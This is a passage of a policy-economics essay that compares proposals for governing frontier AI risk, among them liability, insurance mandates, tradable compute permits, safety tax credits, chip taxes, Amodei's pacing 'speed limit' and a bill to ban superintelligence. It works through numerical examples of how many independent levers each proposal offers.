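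American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change these rules, and points out that any policy on AI risk needs some estimate of the danger. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed.

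A harder problem is that near misses may be too rare. If only one in ten systems as dangerous as this one ever causes a small accident that reveals the danger, the developer would expect to pay 200 million dollars for creating 2 billion dollars of expected harm. To make up the difference, the court would have to award 20 billion after such an accident, which could still bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts that the method works badly if near misses are unlikely.

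Liability has one setting, the share of the expected harm that developers pay. It affects how fast they go, when they release a model, how many monitors they run and how much safety research they do for their own use. It doesn't correct the spillovers or the race. Weil (2024) makes the same point in *The limits of liability*, calling the danger to third parties the primary market failure but adding that safety research is a public good and that a winner-take-all race may distort the market further. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for the research, and international agreements and exemptions from competition law for the race.

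One of Weil's examples shows how liability can fail to slow the race. Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and get closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next system causes harm. Nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable. OpenAI would be liable, but it would still have hurried if the business it stood to lose outweighed the added danger.

#### The case for a smaller role

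Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until government agencies can regulate AI directly, by writing safety rules or approving models. In Weil's account, they doubt that lawsuits can deal with very large harms and worry that the law changes too slowly and that irrational developers will go ahead regardless. They also suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It caps American nuclear operators' liability and makes them insure up to the cap, while the public bears any losses above it. Detailed safety rules take the place of full liability. Weil replies that regulators know how to make a nuclear power station safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe.

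The worry about irrational developers is a good one, because liability works through what a company expects to pay. Weil would have legislatures write the liability rules in advance and require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer with neither an affordable policy nor enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. This is sensible, but it adds a second instrument.

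Van der Merwe and colleagues also argue that AI benefits people who do not pay for it, so strict liability could discourage useful work. Weil would reward those benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. In Choi and colleagues' model, where the firm chose only when to release, reduced liability alone was enough. If the firm could also make its product safer, it would do too little, because at the reduced liability of 10, each percentage point off the chance of an unsafe product is worth 0.11 to the firm and 0.33 to society. Full liability of 30 and a payment of 2 for each safe product would get both decisions right, so Weil has the stronger argument on this point.

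### Paying before anything goes wrong

With insurance, a developer starts paying premiums as soon as it deploys a model, and the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of the developer's own. The drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers of frontier AI could more than make up for this by monitoring their customers and pricing each one's risk, but probably will not unless the government steps in. Its author, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a narrow mandate. It would cover only catastrophic risks and stop developers from using an insurer that they own and that covers nobody else. It would also encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which belongs to its customers.

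A single insurer covering every company has more reason to fund safety research. In an earlier example, a project costing 80 million dollars would cut expected claims against each of three companies by 30 million. An insurer that covered one company would save only 30 million and refuse to pay for the project, while an insurer that covered all three would save 90 million and fund it. The law contains a single requirement, but the insurer then has two instruments, the premium for each company and a shared research budget, which affect different decisions.

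This all depends on how much the insurer would have to pay out. If its policies pay at most 20 billion dollars and a catastrophe costs a trillion, the insurer counts only a fiftieth of the harm, and the same project saves it 1.8 million dollars. Insurance also leaves the contest in place, as liability does. A mutual insurer might go further and charge its members extra for haste, because they would all do better if they all went more slowly. Competition authorities would probably treat that as a cartel, so it might need the kind of exemption Weil mentions.

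*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) had earlier proposed that the government insure losses too large for any private insurer to cover. Developers would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size, based on the compute used and the estimated risk. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages, partly because a company facing an unpredictable jury might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on safety research.

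Without a risk estimate, a fee may not reward care. The fee for an American nuclear power station was its maximum power multiplied by fixed figures, so once an operator had chosen the station's size, taking more care did not lower the fee. A fee based only on AI compute would have the same defect. Trout would get the estimates by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying most for answers that turn out more common than the other respondents predicted. Respondents then earn most by answering honestly, as long as most people do. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, which would remove its reason to understate its own risk. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees.

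Some of the revenue would go to safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Companies choose which projects to support, and the government tops up their contributions. To set a project's total funding, the government adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If three companies each give 1 million dollars, the project receives 9 million, of which the government pays 6 million. An extra dollar from one company would then bring the project about 3 dollars. A company that gets a third of the benefit of a shared result therefore has the same incentive to contribute as the three would have if they decided together.

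The fee and the match are independent. Raising the fee makes a large or risky training run more expensive, and the match makes shared research cheaper. Neither corrects the contest, which could also make the match less effective. A company trying to beat its two rivals may not want to help make their models safer, especially if they would use the results to go faster, so it would contribute less than the formula assumes.

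### Permits with a risk multiplier

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with better ones would need fewer permits for the same compute. The regulator therefore has two settings, the cap and the risk multiplier, which is the number of permits required per unit of compute.

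Both kinds of proposal are useful. Suppose a unit of compute adds $4 of risk if the developer has weak safeguards and $1 if it has strong ones. Each unit also lets the developer take $3 of business from rivals. To correct both effects, the developer should pay $7 a unit with weak safeguards and $4 with strong ones.

| Permits per unit, weak safeguards | Permits per unit, strong safeguards | Permit price | Charge, weak | Charge, strong |
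|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.00 | 7 | 4 |

If the multiplier depends only on the danger, as in the top row, developers save the correct 3 dollars by improving their safeguards, but compute is 3 dollars too cheap for everyone. A tighter cap raises the permit price, but it also makes the reward for safeguards too large, and careful developers still go too fast. In the bottom row, both amounts are correct because the regulator has accounted for the contest when setting the multiplier. Christoph does not suggest this, though the scheme would allow it.

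Under a fixed cap, better safeguards also lead to more training. If every developer needed half as many permits per unit of compute, the same permits would cover twice the compute. The extra training is acceptable if the multiplier measures danger well, but reckless otherwise. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split large runs to stay below the threshold.

Permits do not address spillovers. Christoph would auction the permits and spend the revenue on audits, testing facilities and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. The amount spent would be a third setting if the government chose it separately from the auction revenue.

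### Credits, and a chip tax with a promise attached

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies put tens or even hundreds of dollars into capabilities for every dollar they put into safety. They also argue that making companies pay for the danger they create is largely politically infeasible in the United States, because politicians think it would handicap only American companies. They therefore turn to the tax code, which can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Their main proposal is a tax credit for safety research. They would also give customers incentives to buy secure products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety programmes.

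The credit is designed not to affect speed, which makes it easier to pass but much more expensive. A company that bears all the danger it creates gains $30 million from the same $80 million research project, so a credit for 63 percent of the cost is enough to make it go ahead. A company that bears only a tenth of its danger gains $3 million and needs a credit of 97 percent. At that rate, almost anything a company can label safety research is worth doing for the company. A company could also take the credit and keep the results secret, unless the government paid only for published work.

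Taking back tax benefits penalizes companies financially for danger, but the penalty can't exceed the benefits a company received. Making products safer for customers is a separate gain, and competition already encourages it to some extent.

The economist Charles Jones (2025) ended *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a talk to other economists, by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and use the revenue for safety research. The chip tax and the research budget are two independent instruments if the government sets each one separately. If the law requires all the revenue to go to research, the government can choose only the tax rate.

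Suppose AI companies buy 10 million chips a year, and every 1,000 dollars of tax per chip reduces that by 100,000 chips.

| Tax per chip (dollars) | Chips bought (millions) | Research budget (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 9.7 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 90 |
| 27,600 | 7.2 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 5.0 | 250 |

If the danger justifies a tax of 10,000 dollars, research gets 90 billion whether it needs 30 billion or 200 billion. To spend 200 billion on research, the government would have to nearly triple the tax. If it could choose what share of the revenue to spend, or add money from other taxes, it could set both the tax and the research budget correctly.

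How much research needs depends on other things. Jones's earlier paper of the same title (2025) derives a rule in which safety spending, as a ratio to consumption, equals the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of life. If 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, the risk is 1 percent, and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is

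0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent

Jones considers these figures cautious. Across many simulations, the best amount to spend averages more than 8 percent of national income. In about a third of them it is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Even 1 percent would be roughly 290 billion dollars a year in the United States, more than the chip tax in the example can raise at any tax rate.

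The rule does not depend on the number of chips sold. The two instruments may even need to move in opposite directions. If researchers found a much better way to make models safe, the discovery would often justify a larger research budget, and also a lower chip tax because each chip would be less dangerous. An earmark can only raise or lower the tax and the budget together. Earmarking may still help a tax pass a legislature, and a badly sized research budget is better than none.

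#### A tax for each harm

Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI's harms differ too much for a single AI tax, and that governments should match each tax to a particular harm and purpose. Their argument, made from the perspective of tax law, is close to the independence test.

Data centres are the clearest case for using several policy instruments. An Ohio utility told households to expect a bill increase of 27 dollars in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Data centres can raise bills both by using more electricity and by making demand uncertain, since utilities may build for demand that never arrives and recover the cost from other customers. A tax on electricity encourages a data centre to use less, and a tax on reserved capacity encourages it to forecast its needs accurately. An operator can do either without the other, so a government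 that cares about both needs two charges. Ohio's regulator already encourages accurate forecasts by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years.

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share AI's gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. They present the tax as a steady source of money for regulators. But one rate will rarely serve all three purposes. The better a tax discourages an activity, the less it raises, and regulators must pay inspectors even in years when companies behave well. Faivre and Cen describe taxation as a complement to other policies and consider it a poor remedy for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Its practical advantage in the United States is that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other legislation needs a larger majority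 in the Senate.

### The packages of autumn 2026

Politicians and companies have mostly proposed packages of measures. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. For now they remain voluntary (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

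All four layers affect the same decision, how carefully a company handles its own models. They may strengthen one another, but auditing does not change how fast a company moves or pay it to share its safety research. The accord is therefore close to a single instrument under the rank condition, and making it binding would not add another. The audits could still be valuable to an insurer setting a premium or a regulator setting a permit multiplier, since both need an outside assessment of the danger, which the accord could provide.

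In the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for two levers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI by itself), and pacing the frontier generally.

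The five principles amount to roughly two independent levers, one more than the accord has. The assessments, tests and evaluators all concern how well companies know and control the danger of their models, and the speed limit and the pacing both concern speed.

The speed limit would be a waiting period after each new frontier model, during which its developer could use it for safety research but not to improve the capabilities of later models. Each extra day would delay capability work and give safety researchers another day's head start with the best available model. A tax on compute would not provide that head start. Like research subsidies, the rule would be open to safety-washing.

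Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though it may lengthen it. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 is about what we would expect from the contest effect, since Anthropic is waiting alone.

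Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. On Häggström's optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, six such waits would add 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, a meaningful delay if safety researchers use it well.

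None of the five principles funds shared safety research. Amodei relies on what the essay calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods and other companies copy them. To encourage this, Amodei asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. This pressure probably works for practices that recruits notice and care about, but it gives companies less reason to fund a costly project on a rare kind of failure that few applicants have heard of. The main evidence for the effect is Amodei's own experience. A matching fund like Trout's would pay for shared safety research without changing the rest of the plan.

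### Stopping development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest on speed. As Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. They define this as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had set rules and a way to review models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Cappelletti writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

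A ban can only set the amount of an activity to zero, and in some cases that is enough. If building a superintelligent system does more harm than good at any speed and with any precautions, the best amount is zero. The other market failures then become irrelevant, because nobody has to choose a speed or a level of care, there is no prize to race for, and safety research for such systems would have no users.

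The main dispute is whether zero is the right amount. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the happy ending more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because the case against a ban depends heavily on that ending. Häggström compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver cannot see the edge. Slowing down does not remove the danger, so the driver should stop. But this is an argument for stopping only until the fog clears, and safety research would clear it.

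The same is true of the pause in the bill. Once the agency has its rules, companies will again compete to finish first and be reluctant to help one another. The approval requirement would give developers a strong reason to do safety research, because they could not sell a model without convincing the agency. But the first developer to do so would have the market to itself for a while, so it would want to keep its methods secret. Companies would race to get a model approved instead of racing to build one, which would be safer, but the spillovers would remain. In their summary, Sanders and Casar task the agency with monitoring frontier systems, supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and overseeing the destruction of any superintelligence. They do not mention paying for safety research, which is what would make the pause useful.

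The ban would make the other failures irrelevant for the systems it covers, while the pause would only postpone them for the rest. Which systems are banned and which are paused depends on the definition. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain", and a court that took a generous view of what counts as a broad range of tasks could find that the permanent ban covers much of what the bill seems only to pause.

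A ban in the United States would stop American companies from racing one another, but a foreign developer could carry on, and Americans would still bear part of the danger. Sanders and Casar would therefore commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. If those efforts failed, the ban would slow only some competitors, and the government would need other ways to reduce the danger from the rest.
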